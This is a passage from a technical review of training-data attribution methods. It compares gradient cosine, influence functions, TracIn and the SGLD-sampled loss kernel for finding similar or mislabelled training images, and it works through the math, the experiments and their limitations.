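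The experiments used six datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, two collections of short texts (questions and news items) and two tables of numerical measurements. A logistic regression and a small neural network were trained on each, and CIFAR-10 was also used with MobileNetV2, the 2.2-million-weight network mentioned earlier, making 13 combinations of dataset and model. Each test was run ten times, with a fresh sample of 500 test examples each time. The training sets were small, with 5,000 images for CIFAR-10, although the CIFAR-10 models had first been trained on the full training set.

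The table below gives the average success rates on the two class tests. "Relative influence" is the modified influence score from *RelatIF*, which is also normalised.

| Score | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Gradient dot product | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
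| Relative influence | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Fisher kernel | passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Last-layer activation cosine | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| All-layer activation cosine | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Last-layer activation dot product | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Cosine between raw inputs | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |

The gradient cosine has the highest average on both class tests and passes the randomisation test, so Hanawa and colleagues recommend it for explaining predictions by similar examples.

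Their account of why the other gradient scores fail is convincing, because they also tried normalising those scores by length, with nothing else changed. For the small network on CIFAR-10, this raised the Fisher kernel's success on the identical class test from 0.20 to 0.93. For influence functions on the news items, it raised the neural network's success from 0.24 to 1.00. With MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, the gradient dot product scored 0.26 and the cosine, its normalised form, scored 0.99.

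But gradient length was not the only problem with influence functions. On CIFAR-10 with the small network, they scored 0.10 before normalising and 0.12 after, and with ten classes a random choice would score about 0.10. The inverse Hessian may also have been poorly estimated, which dividing by length would not fix.

### What the class tests reward

The identical class test doesn't show that the gradient cosine gives the best explanations, because the score uses the same labels that the test checks. A score of 1 for any two images with the same label and 0 otherwise would pass every time, but the user would see a random picture from the predicted class.

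In logistic regression on CIFAR-10, the gradient cosine is exactly the cosine between the two images' pixels times the cosine between their residuals. The pixel cosine alone passed the identical class test for 26% of test images, and multiplying by the residual cosine raised this to 100%. The model's accuracy was only 35%. So a classifier that has learned very little can still get a perfect result on this test, and the neighbours may be just the closest pixel matches with the right label.

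The identical subclass test is fairer, since the labels that the score uses don't include the original classes. The labels still help the gradient cosine rank candidates from the other merged class lower, while an activation score has to separate the two merged classes without them. A better comparison would restrict the activation scores to candidates with the predicted label. This takes no extra computation, but Hanawa and colleagues did not include it.

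The averages also cover text and tables as well as images. On CIFAR-10, the only photographs in the study, the results look different.

| Score, on CIFAR-10 | Identical class, MobileNetV2 | Identical class, small network | Identical subclass, MobileNetV2 | Identical subclass, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
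| Last-layer activation cosine | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| All-layer activation cosine | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

With MobileNetV2, the more accurate of the two networks, activations do about as well as the gradient cosine on the identical class test. On the subclass test, the cosine between activations from all layers beats the gradient cosine with both networks, and by a large margin with MobileNetV2. The all-layer score was rejected because it failed the randomisation test, but it failed on MNIST and one of the tables, where its rank correlations were 0.78 and 0.77. On CIFAR-10 its correlations were close to zero, at 0.02 and 0.09. Someone choosing a score for photographs on this evidence alone could reasonably choose activations.

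The success rates above cover only the top-ranked image. Hanawa and colleagues also checked whether the top ten all belonged to the right group. For MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, the gradient cosine's top ten all had the predicted class for 92% of test images, but all came from the same original class for only 6%. The top ten can therefore share a label and still include quite different kinds of picture.

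### Plausible to users, faithful to the model

Another objection is that the two class tests measure whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces users, rather than faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge this and use the randomisation test as a minimal check of faithfulness. Suppose a network classifies a cat as an animal because of the grass behind it, and it learned to use grass from a training image of a frog. The subclass test would count the frog image as wrong even though it is the faithful explanation.

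One of their examples shows how easily a plausible neighbour can turn up. The test item was a news headline about John Kerry widening his lead in a California poll. The influence function returned a headline about the death of a Greek judo athlete, while the gradient cosine returned one about a poll that put George Bush two points ahead of Kerry. The cosine between the raw inputs, which uses no model, also returned the Bush poll headline, which most readers would find the more convincing match.

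Hanawa and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They present the tests as minimal requirements, so passing all three doesn't prove that a score is right. They cite research showing that people stop relying on an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes, and argue that a user told "this is a cat because that dog is similar" will dismiss even a correct prediction. They concede that some users might accept a frog as a reason for calling a cat an animal, but say that not everyone has the same taxonomy in mind. They merged the classes at random so that no particular taxonomy would favour one of the scores.

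They also considered whether the models distinguish the subclasses at all, because any faithful score would fail the test if a model didn't. Plots of the hidden activations showed fairly clear clusters for the digits and the questions, but only vague ones for CIFAR-10 and the news items.

The argument about trust is a good reason not to show users the gradient dot product's top images, but it doesn't justify treating a higher success rate as a sign of better explanations among the remaining scores. The plots are also least reassuring for photographs, which matter most here. If a network only weakly separates cats from frogs after the merge, a faithful score should sometimes mix them up.

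The randomisation test is also a weak check of faithfulness. Passing it shows only that the ranking depends on the weights, and a ranking that fails may still be good. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) computed attribution scores for 100 test examples with both a trained network and a randomly initialised one, and found that the scores from untrained networks beat a random baseline. If an untrained network's ranking contains some real information, a good ranking from the trained network might well correlate with it and so fail the test.

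### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly adopted the cosine without testing it again. Bacha and George chose it mainly because of the three tests from 2020, and partly because it requires no Hessian. *Select or Project?* (2026) and *Influcoder* (2026), both about language models, use it so that examples with long gradients don't dominate. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) attributes its use in LESS, a method for selecting training texts, to a similar concern that long answers would otherwise dominate. These choices show that the argument about length is widely accepted, but they are not independent evidence that the cosine ranks images well.

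Bacha and George trained a small network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images and held back the rest. For each of 50 test images, they selected the 20 held-back images with the highest gradient cosine and took one training step on each. The test image's loss fell by 0.22 on average, so training on the selected images helped. They did not compare these images with ones chosen at random from the same class or by dot product, so it remains unclear how much of the benefit came from the ranking.

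*CompassPlay* (2026) provides the most direct recent comparison of the two scores, though it uses them for a different purpose. One component proposes training problems for a language model and is rewarded according to how well each problem's gradient matches a reference gradient. Two training runs differed only in whether the match was measured by a dot product or a cosine. On problems unlike the training ones, the dot-product run led early, but the cosine run overtook it around step 160. Over the last quarter of training, the cosine run averaged 58.3% accuracy on familiar kinds of problem and 48.1% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 56.0% and 45.2% for the dot-product run. These results mildly support normalising, but both runs used the same single random seed, and a score that works well as a training signal won't necessarily give good explanations.

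*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) changes what the score measures instead of rescaling it. It scores a set of training examples by how much the model's uncertainty about the reference would increase without them. This is meant to credit examples that reduce the model's uncertainty rather than those that stand out because they are mislabeled.

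### Using length to find mislabelled images

Gradient length, which the cosine discards, is useful for finding wrong labels. Suppose someone labels a cat picture "truck". If the network has learned what cats look like, it gives "truck" a low probability, so the picture has a long residual and a long gradient. The gradient dot product of an image with itself is its squared gradient length, so one can sort the training set by this self-score and inspect the highest-scoring images. (For scores based on perturbed weights, one can use the variance of an image's loss in the same way.) The cosine can't rank images this way because every image has a cosine of 1 with itself.

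TracIn's success at this on CIFAR-10 in 2020, described earlier, is more impressive given how Garima and colleagues chose the wrong labels. They trained a model on the correct data, then gave each selected image the wrong label to which this model assigned the highest probability. A cat was therefore more likely to be labelled "dog" than "truck", which makes the errors harder to spot than random ones. The network trained on the altered labels reached 99.6% accuracy on its own training set, so by the end it had memorised nearly all the errors, and their residuals must have become much shorter. Adding up self-scores from earlier checkpoints probably helped, because the wrong labels would still have stood out then.

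Correcting the labels found this way also improved test accuracy more than correcting those found by influence functions or representer points. But an unusual photograph with the right label can also have a long gradient, and Garima and colleagues assume that a person will check the list.

More recent results suggest that the choice of gradient method matters less than it seemed to in 2020. *Integrated Influence* (2025) took 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, changed 10% of the labels at random, and compared several methods by self-score. Its own method came first, but all of them had similar AUCs (the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one). The training sets were small and the errors were random, which made the task easier than the one TracIn was tested on.

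Similarity between activations can also reveal wrong labels, without any gradients. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (Dang, Nguyen and Inoue, 2025) uses the activations just before the last layer to find each training example's nearest neighbours among 1,000 examples from a validation set. If few of the neighbours have the same label as the training example, its label is suspect. If more than 80% of them share some label, the method can replace the example's label with that one.

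They tested this only on text, mainly with the language model BERT, which they first fine-tuned on the mislabelled data. Detection was usually less accurate with three Llama models that had no such training. The label errors were either random, systematic (each class always mistaken for one other class) or concentrated in a tight cluster of similar texts. The table gives BERT's test accuracy on a set of web search snippets after they removed the 20% of training texts that each method ranked as most suspect and retrained the model.

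| Method used to remove texts | Random errors | Systematic errors | Concentrated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 88.6% | 82.5% | 79.4% |
| Lowest label probability | 86.1% | 87.4% | 78.0% |
| Gradient dot product | 86.5% | 82.0% | 78.7% |
| Gradient cosine | 73.8% | 83.3% | 82.2% |
| TracIn | 85.5% | 81.7% | 76.7% |
| Activation neighbours, by cosine | 89.4% | 85.0% | 81.5% |

Only the neighbour method improved accuracy for all three kinds of error. The gradient cosine was the best method for concentrated errors and by far the worst for random ones, which supports Dang and colleagues' conclusion that gradient methods are unstable for this task. They did not test self-scores. Their gradient methods compared each training text with a reference set and treated the most negative scores as signs of a wrong label, so the results do not directly test gradient length. Sorting by label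 probability is the closest method in the table to sorting by residual length, and it gave the best result for systematic errors.

Unlike a self-score, the neighbour method requires a set of examples with trustworthy labels. When 10% of the snippet labels were wrong, the neighbour method's detection accuracy with BERT was 89% for random errors but only 64% for concentrated ones.

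## Correlating losses while the weights are perturbed

The gradient dot product and the gradient cosine compare two images at a single setting of the weights. The loss kernel, which was used to produce the rows of ImageNet pictures, measures how the two images' losses vary together when the weights are moved many times, each time by a noticeable distance.

### Covariance and correlation of losses

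Let w* be the trained weights, and let p be a probability distribution over weight settings near w*, known as the probe distribution. Adam and colleagues define the loss kernel K and its normalised form R as

$$K(z, z') = \mathrm{Cov}_{w\sim p}\big[\ell(w, z),\, \ell(w, z')\big], \qquad R(z,z') = \frac{K(z,z')}{\sqrt{K(z,z)\,K(z',z')}}$$

The covariance K is the average product of the two losses' deviations from their means, taken over perturbed copies of the model. R is the ordinary correlation between the losses and is set to zero if either loss never changes. Multiplying every loss by 10 would multiply K by 100 and leave R unchanged.

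The two-weight example shows how correlating losses differs from comparing gradients. The reference's loss gradient is (2, 1), and A, B and C have gradients (1, 0.5), (6, −2) and (0, 2). Suppose the probe distribution varies the two weights independently, with variance 1/8 for the first and 1 for the second. Four equally likely copies of the model are enough to reproduce those variances. The table shows how much each loss changes in each copy if we treat the losses as linear in the weights.

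| Movement of the two weights | Reference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.35, 1) | 1.71 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 2 |
| (0.35, −1) | −0.29 | −0.15 | 4.12 | −2 |
| (−0.35, 1) | 0.29 | 0.15 | −4.12 | 2 |
| (−0.35, −1) | −1.71 | −0.85 | −0.12 | −2 |

A's loss always changes by half as much as the reference's, so their correlation is 1. B's loss barely changes in the first and last copies, where the reference's changes most, and it moves the opposite way in the other two. The covariance can also be computed from the gradients by multiplying the two images' gradient entries for each weight by that weight's variance and adding up the products. For B this gives 12/8 − 2 = −0.5.

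| Candidate | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine | Loss covariance | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| B | 10 | 0.71 | −0.5 | −0.14 |
| C | 2 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.82 |

The four scores rank the images in four different orders. A small training step on B would lower the reference's loss more than a step on A or C, yet B's loss has a negative covariance with the reference's. Changing the first weight moves these two losses in the same direction, while changing the second moves them in opposite directions, and under the probe distribution the first weight hardly moves while the second moves freely. Whether the covariance is the better score therefore depends on whether there is a good reason to let some weights move more than others.

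### Many weight settings, one classifier

Adam and colleagues' reason is that the trained weights are partly arbitrary. Suppose the first weight in the example feeds into a ReLU unit and the second leads out of it. Doubling all the weights that feed into the unit, along with its bias, doubles its activation. Halving all the weights that lead out of it cancels this, so the classifier returns the same probabilities for every picture. But its loss is now half as sensitive to the first weight and twice as sensitive to the second. The reference's gradient becomes (1, 2), and the gradient dot products become 2.5 for A, −5 for B and 8 for C. This reverses the ranking, from B, A, C to C, A, B. Normalising the gradients doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking by cosine also changes, from A, B, C to A, C, B.

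Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with models in which many weight settings give the same function. One of its main ideas is to study the whole set of settings with low loss instead of a single point. Adam and colleagues start from the settings that are almost as good as the trained ones:

$$W_\epsilon = \{\, w : L(w) - L(w^*) < \epsilon \,\}$$

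Here L is the loss summed over the n training images. If two images' losses rise and fall together across this set of weights, their connection is less likely to be an accident of the particular weights that training reached.

### The probe distribution

Averaging over the low-loss set directly is impractical because the set has millions of dimensions and an awkward boundary. Adam and colleagues first replace the boundary with a factor exp(−βL(w)), which makes settings with higher training loss less likely. A larger β, the inverse temperature, has much the same effect as a smaller ε. They prove that averages under this factor for all β contain the same information as integrals over the low-loss sets for all ε. In practice they use a single β, which gives one weighted average over all levels of loss.

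The set may also include good solutions that are far from the one under study. A second factor therefore makes a setting less likely the farther it is from the trained weights:

$$p(w) \;\propto\; \exp\big(-\beta L(w)\big)\,\exp\Big(-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w - w^*\|^2\Big)$$

The localisation strength γ controls how quickly the second factor falls. On its own, this factor would give every weight a normal distribution with variance 1/γ. Where the training loss curves upwards, the first factor narrows the distribution further. If γ = 1 and βL has curvature 7 along the first weight and none along the second, the variances are 1/(7 + 1) = 1/8 and 1/(0 + 1) = 1, as in the two-weight example.

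In Bayesian terms, p is a posterior with a normal prior centred on the trained weights. An ordinary posterior has β = 1. For ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images, Adam and colleagues set nβ to 20, so β is about 0.000016. This makes the low-loss requirement fairly lenient. If a perturbed copy's average training loss is 0.1 higher than the trained model's, the first factor makes the copy about seven times less likely. With β = 1, it would be e to the power 128,000 times less likely. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use the same distribution and tune nβ as a single setting. They argue that the effective amount of data for a network trained by gradient steps need not equal n.

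### Drawing perturbed copies of the model

No one can sample from p exactly for a large network, so Adam and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), an algorithm from 2011. It starts at the trained weights and repeatedly applies

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\frac{n\beta}{m}\sum_{k\in B_t}\nabla\ell(w_t, z_k) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\;\xi_t$$

where ε is now the step size, B_t is a random batch of m training images and ξ_t is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The first term in the brackets is an ordinary training gradient, which keeps the training loss low. The second pulls the weights back towards w*. The last term adds random noise, without which the weights would simply stay near w*.

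With the ImageNet settings (a step size of 0.00005 and γ = 4,000), the pull removes 10% of each weight's displacement at every step, and the noise adds a random change of about 0.007. If the training loss had no effect, a weight would typically end up about 0.016 from its trained value.

Adam and colleagues ran 15 separate sequences of steps, called chains, with batches of 256 images from the full ImageNet training set. They discarded the first 100 steps of each chain, so that the weights had time to spread out from w*, and kept the next 500 draws. At each of these 7,500 draws, they ran the perturbed network on 10,000 validation images and stored all the losses. The estimate of K is then the sample covariance:

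$$\hat K(z, z') = \frac{1}{CT - 1}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\ell(w_{c,t}, z) - \hat\mu(z)\big)\big(\ell(w_{c,t}, z') - \hat\mu(z')\big)$$

for C chains of T draws, where μ̂ is an image's average loss over all of them. If the losses are still climbing when the program starts to keep draws, they climb together, and the shared drift gives unrelated images a positive covariance. Discarding the early steps is meant to prevent this.

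The ImageNet run took three hours on four A100 graphics processors. Nearly all the computation was in the 75 million forward passes on validation images, since the sampling steps needed gradients for only about 2.3 million training images. Ranking candidates by gradient cosine for one reference takes one gradient for the reference and one for each of the 10,000 candidates. The comparison changes somewhat for a table of all pairs, because the uncompressed gradients of 10,000 images would take up about 70 billion numbers for a network of roughly 7 million weights, while the stored losses take up 75 million. The loss kernel also needs no per-image gradients, only code that can run and train the network.

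### The covariance when the perturbations are small

For small perturbations, one can work out what the covariance measures. Assume that w* is a minimum of the training loss and that the probe distribution is approximately normal around it. Its covariance matrix is then

$$S = (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}$$

where H is the Hessian of L and I is the identity matrix. Write Δ for the movement of the weights, g and g′ for the loss gradients on the two images, and G and G′ for the Hessians of their losses. Each loss changes by roughly

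$$g\cdot\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top G\,\Delta$$

The two linear parts have covariance gᵀSg′. A linear part and a quadratic part have none, because their product changes sign when Δ does and a normal distribution gives Δ and −Δ the same probability. The two quadratic parts contribute a trace:

$$K(z,z') \approx g^\top S\, g' + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(G\,S\,G'\,S\big)$$

Kreer and colleagues derive the first term for β = 1 with localisation, and the second term without localisation. The same calculation covers the general case.

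The first term is the gradient dot product with each direction scaled by how freely the weights can move in it. Directions in which a small movement would sharply raise the training loss count for less. This keeps the comparison among models about as good as the trained one. But if the losses on a great many training images depend on a weight, the training loss tends to keep that weight nearly fixed, so it adds little to the term even when the losses on both images being compared depend on it.

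If γ is much larger than the curvature, S is close to I/γ, which weights all directions almost equally. In the two-weight example, raising γ from 1 to 100 gives variances of 1/107 and 1/100. The loss covariance then ranks the candidates in the same order as the gradient dot product, and the loss correlations (1.00, 0.69 and 0.46) are close to the gradient cosines.

The ImageNet settings may be nearer to this case than the theory behind the method suggests. With nβ = 20 and γ = 4,000, the training loss constrains a direction more than the localisation does only if the average loss has curvature above 200 in that direction. Most directions in a trained network are probably much flatter. To first order, the ImageNet correlations would then be similar to gradient cosines. Comparing the two would show how much the sampling adds, but Adam and colleagues don't do this.

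Strong localisation also brings back the rescaling problem. Rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit changes both the gradients and the curvature. Without localisation, these changes would cancel in gᵀSg′, but the term γI stays fixed and prevents this. Adam and colleagues suggest that a version of the kernel defined for unlimited training data might not depend on how the network is parameterised, but they leave this to future work.

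The effect of the second term is clearest when both gradients are zero. A gradient score can't compare the images in that case, because the dot product is zero and the cosine is undefined, but the losses can still vary together if they curve. With a single weight of variance s and two losses with second derivatives h and h′, the covariance is hh′s²/2 and the correlation is 1. The other terms of the same order in s combine the slope of one loss with the third derivative of the other, so they are zero when the gradients are.

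The loss kernel does not necessarily solve the problem of well-fitted images, whose gradients are too short to have a reliable direction, because with softmax probabilities the curvature shrinks as fast as the gradient. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the wrong class a small probability δ. As a function of the difference between the two raw scores, the loss has a slope of size δ and a curvature of about δ. If the perturbations change that difference by the same amount for two such images, with variance s, the gradient term of the covariance is δδ′s and the curvature term is about δδ′s²/2. The curvature term equals the gradient term only when s reaches 2, however small δ and δ′ are. So the loss kernel goes beyond gradients when the perturbations are large, and a good fit alone is not enough.

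### Images that use separate weights

Adam and colleagues prove in three short steps that the loss covariance between two groups of training images is zero if the model handles the groups with entirely separate weights. This means that the weights split into two sets, w_A and w_B, where the losses on the first group depend only on w_A and the losses on the second only on w_B.

1. The training loss is a sum over images, so it splits into L_A(w_A) + L_B(w_B). The squared distance from the trained weights splits in the same way.
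2. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the probe distribution is a product of one distribution over w_A and another over w_B. The two sets of weights therefore vary independently.
3. A loss that depends only on w_A is then independent of a loss that depends only on w_B, and independent quantities have zero covariance.

A score near zero doesn't show that the network processes two images separately. For example, with variances of 1/8 and 1, a candidate with gradient (4, −1) has a covariance of 8/8 − 1 = 0 with the reference, although both losses depend on both weights.

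Adam and colleagues doubt that the assumption is realistic. In real networks, a single unit often serves several unrelated purposes (polysemanticity). They suggest that mechanisms may separate only after a change of coordinates. The proof still holds after a rotation, because a rotation leaves distances from the trained weights unchanged. It would therefore be enough for the two mechanisms to use perpendicular directions in weight space. The proof doesn't hold after a general stretching of the coordinates.

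For an image classifier, the assumption can't hold exactly. Every class's raw score appears in the denominator of the softmax, so the loss on a dog picture depends at least slightly on the weights for "truck". All pictures also pass through the same early layers. At best, the losses on images with little in common will have a small covariance.

### A test with two kinds of arithmetic

To see whether anything like this happens in a trained network, Adam and colleagues trained a single two-layer transformer to do both addition and division modulo 97, where numbers start again from 0 after 96. For example, 60 + 50 is 13, and 1/2 is 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which is 1 modulo 97. The two tasks had separate vocabularies, so the number 5 had a different symbol in an addition than in a division. Training continued until the network got every training example right.

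They then computed the loss kernel for 10,000 inputs, half from each task, using 30 chains with 800 draws each. The covariances between additions and divisions were roughly normally distributed in a narrow range around zero. The covariances within each task were much larger, with a long tail of high values. A two-dimensional map of the correlations showed one cluster for each task and a small third cluster for divisions of 0, whose answer is always 0. Even a single axis, computed from how much the inputs' average losses changed under perturbation, separated the tasks with an AUC of 0.931.

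The result agrees with the theorem, but it doesn't confirm that the network uses separate mechanisms. Adam and colleagues say they don't understand the network well enough to know whether it meets the theorem's conditions. The separate vocabularies also make the test easier, because the weights that turn input symbols into activations are separate for the two tasks by design. Some of the separation would therefore exist even if the rest of the network handled both tasks in the same way. The tasks would be harder to separate if they used the same symbols for numbers and differed only in the symbol for the operation.

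Sampling may not have been necessary, since gradient cosines may separate the tasks too. The gradient of the loss on an addition problem is zero for every input weight that belongs to the division symbols. The experiment shows that the loss kernel can recover an obvious split between tasks, which is a reasonable first requirement, but it doesn't show an advantage over methods that need less computation.

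### Loss variance and wrong labels

An image's covariance with itself is the variance of its loss across the perturbed copies of the network. Adam and colleagues expected this self-score to be high for images that the network had memorised. A network can classify a typical picture using features that many training images support, and these features still work after small changes to the weights. Fitting a wrong label requires a more precise setting of the weights, so small changes should affect the loss more.

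They randomly mislabelled 1,000 ImageNet training images and trained Inception-v1 to convergence on the altered data. The average loss variance was 2.138 for mislabelled images and 1.112 for the others. Using the variance to detect wrong labels gave an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 95.8%. The mislabelled images also formed a separate cluster in a map of the kernel.

They connect this to singular learning theory, where the sum of the loss variances over the training set estimates a quantity called the singular fluctuation. This quantity appears in formulas for the gap between a Bayesian model's errors on training data and on new data. They acknowledge that the connection is only suggestive, because the formulas concern average generalisation rather than the memorisation of particular images.

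An area of 95.8% is high, but it doesn't account for how rare the errors are. Suppose a training set of 1.28 million images had 1,000 wrong labels, and a cut-off caught 90% of them while also flagging 10% of the correctly labelled images. The flagged images would include 900 errors and about 128,000 correct labels. The wrong labels were also random, whereas those in the TracIn test were easier to confuse with the correct ones.

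It is also unclear how much the perturbations contributed. To first order, and with strong localisation, the loss variance is the squared gradient length divided by γ, which would rank images in the same order as the gradient self-score. Adam and colleagues report no results for gradient length or the plain loss on the same images.

The variances suggest that the perturbations were not small. If 1.112 is in the ordinary units of the loss, a correctly labelled image's loss typically differed from its mean by about 1. An increase of 1 would lower the probability of the right label from 90% to 33%. Changes of that size would make the first-order formula unreliable, so the ImageNet correlations may differ from gradient cosines more than the curvature and localisation settings imply. Many of the perturbed copies would also have classified individual images much worse than the trained model did,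 which weakens the case that the kernel compares nearly equivalent solutions.

### Random error in the estimated correlations

Successive draws from a chain are similar, so 500 of them contain less information than 500 independent draws. The published settings are enough to estimate the difference. In a direction where the training loss is flat, each step removes a fraction εγ/2 of the displacement, so successive draws have a correlation of ρ = 1 − εγ/2. For two unrelated images whose losses are linear in the weights, N such draws estimate the loss correlation about as precisely as N(1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²) independent draws.

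| Experiment | γ | Displacement removed per step | Draws kept | Equivalent independent draws | Typical error in a correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ranking | 4,000 | 10% | 7,500 | 790 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet, strong localisation | 1,300 | 6.5% | 6,000 | 400 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet, weak localisation | 100 | 0.5% | 6,000 | 30 | 0.18 |
| Mislabelled images | 4,000 | 2% | 8,000 | 160 | 0.08 |
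| Modular arithmetic | 30,000 | 0.3% | 24,000 | 70 | 0.12 |

These rough figures assume that the program kept a draw at every step and used the update exactly as written above. They don't account for curvature, which makes draws stay correlated for fewer steps, or for the extra noise from using batches.

Even an error of 0.04 can affect a ranking, because a ranking picks out the extremes. Among 10,000 candidates that were all unrelated to the reference, the highest estimated correlation would be about 0.14 by chance. A top five with correlations well above 0.14 is safe from this problem, but if the correlations are close to 0.14, rerunning the sampler could change the top five completely. With γ = 100, chance alone could produce a correlation above 0.6. Rankings at weak and strong localisation therefore differ partly because the correlations are estimated less accurately at weak localisation.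 As expected from this calculation, Adam and colleagues find that the quality of the correlations depends considerably on the total number of draws and that the estimates settle faster when γ is higher.

### Whether the sampler reaches the right distribution

More draws help only if the chains sample from the intended distribution, and nobody has proved that they do for neural networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, review the existing proofs for SGLD and find that they assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the trained weights. Even deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices with no nonlinear functions in between, exceed that limit. With N matrices, the squared-error loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so the gradient grows too fast when N is two or more. Earlier work had shown that such growth makes a version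 of the algorithm with exact gradients diverge. That result concerns sampling over all possible weights, and Hitchcock and Hoogland argue that researchers should instead ask how well samplers explore the neighbourhood of a trained model.

Hitchcock and Hoogland measured this using the local learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the volume of nearby low-loss weight settings shrinks as the permitted loss ε is lowered. If the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, the coefficient is λ. Its value is known exactly for deep linear networks, so they could compare the estimates from five samplers with the true values in networks of up to about 100 million weights.

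Plain SGLD was sensitive to its step size. At step sizes where its average error was close to zero, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. A variant called RMSProp-SGLD, which gives smaller steps to weights with large recent gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and its estimates varied less. Its failures are also easier to notice. In a small language model, it returned invalid numbers when the step size was too large, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates. Kreer and colleagues also got better results over a wider range of settings with samplers of this kind.

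The errors also depended on the shape of the loss around the trained weights. Plain SGLD underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate points, where the loss stays flat in the most directions, but was accurate at more typical points. RMSProp-SGLD overestimated it at typical points, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. They could test typical points only in small networks, where two other samplers did best overall.

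These tests don't directly measure the reliability of an image ranking. The local learning coefficient depends on the average training loss over the perturbed copies, while the loss kernel depends on how individual losses vary together, so a sampler could get one right and the other wrong. But a biased sampler can change a ranking. Suppose the chains in the two-weight example spread too little along the flat second weight, giving it a variance of 1/4 instead of 1. The loss covariances become 0.375 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C, and B moves from last place to first. The loss correlations keep their order in this case, though B's rises from −0.14 to 0.49.

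### Choosing the temperature and the localisation strength

A better sampler would remove the errors that come from step size and chain length, but β and γ would still have to be chosen. They are part of the definition of the probe distribution, so two people who chose different values would be measuring different things even with perfect sampling. Kreer and colleagues say there is not yet a rigorous way to choose them.

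Adam and colleagues tested how much γ matters by comparing whole tables of scores computed at different values of γ. They used centred kernel alignment, a measure that is 1 when two tables are the same up to centring and overall scale. The tables changed little once γ had passed a value somewhere between 900 and 1,500, but at lower values they changed enough to alter which visual properties the neighbours had in common. The tables may have looked stable at high γ because they were approaching a limit. A very large γ turns the kernel into the gradient dot product divided by γ, and the measure ignores overall scale. Even when the alignment is near 1 over some 50 million pairs, the five highest-scoring images for a particular reference could change.

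Kreer and colleagues predict the results of retraining with a Bayesian influence function, which is the same covariance with its sign reversed. On CIFAR-10, they varied γ from 1,000 to 100,000 and nβ from 100 to 3,000. When they discarded the first 100 steps, the predictions were about equally good across these settings, as long as the loss along the chains had levelled off. On a small language model, the quality of the predictions varied considerably with the settings.

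## Whether the most similar training images are the influential ones

When the candidate is a training image, its loss covariance with the reference also estimates its influence on the reference's loss. If the estimate is accurate, the top-ranked training images are the ones that contributed most to the classifier's answer. Retraining the classifier is the only direct way to check whether the estimate is accurate.

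### Changing the weight of one training image

Suppose the candidate z is a training image and its loss counts c times in the training loss:

$$L_c(w) = L(w) + (c-1)\,\ell(w,z)$$

Ordinary training has c = 1, and removing the image means setting c to 0. Let w*(c) be the network weights that minimise L_c. Koh and Liang define influence as the rate at which the reference's loss at w*(c) changes as c changes. At a minimum the gradient of L_c is zero:

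$$\nabla L(w^*(c)) + (c-1)\,\nabla\ell(w^*(c), z) = 0$$

Differentiating this at c = 1 gives H(dw*/dc) + g = 0, where H is the Hessian of the training loss and g is the candidate's loss gradient. The weights therefore move at the rate −H⁻¹g. By the chain rule, the loss on the reference, whose gradient is g′, changes at the rate −g′ᵀH⁻¹g. To keep positive scores for images that help each other, define

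$$I(z, z') = g'^\top H^{-1} g$$

With the minus sign dropped, a positive score predicts how much the loss on the reference image would rise if the model were trained without the candidate. Koh and Liang keep the sign, so in their notation a helpful image has a negative influence on the loss.

The prediction extends a straight line from c = 1 to c = 0. Take a model with one weight that fits the numbers 1, 2 and 6 by minimising half the sum of squared errors. The best weight is their average, 3. Removing the 6 lowers the weight by 1.5, but the formula predicts a fall of 1, because H = 3 and g = 3 − 6 = −3. With 1,000 numbers, the predicted change would be about 0.1% too small.

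Multiplying by H⁻¹ can change which images look helpful. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed the scores with and without H⁻¹. Without it, the scores depend only on the dot product of gradients, and every training image with the test image's label came out as helpful and every other image as harmful, because pixel values are never negative. With H⁻¹, many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image.

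Harmful training examples can matter more than helpful ones. In another experiment, Koh and Liang predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, leaving three who had returned and one who had not, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one misclassified child, those four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The child who had not returned was helpful, and the other three were harmful. A list of the highest scores under the true label would include the helpful child but omit the three who led the model to the mistake. The signs reverse under the predicted label, so those three would rank highest.

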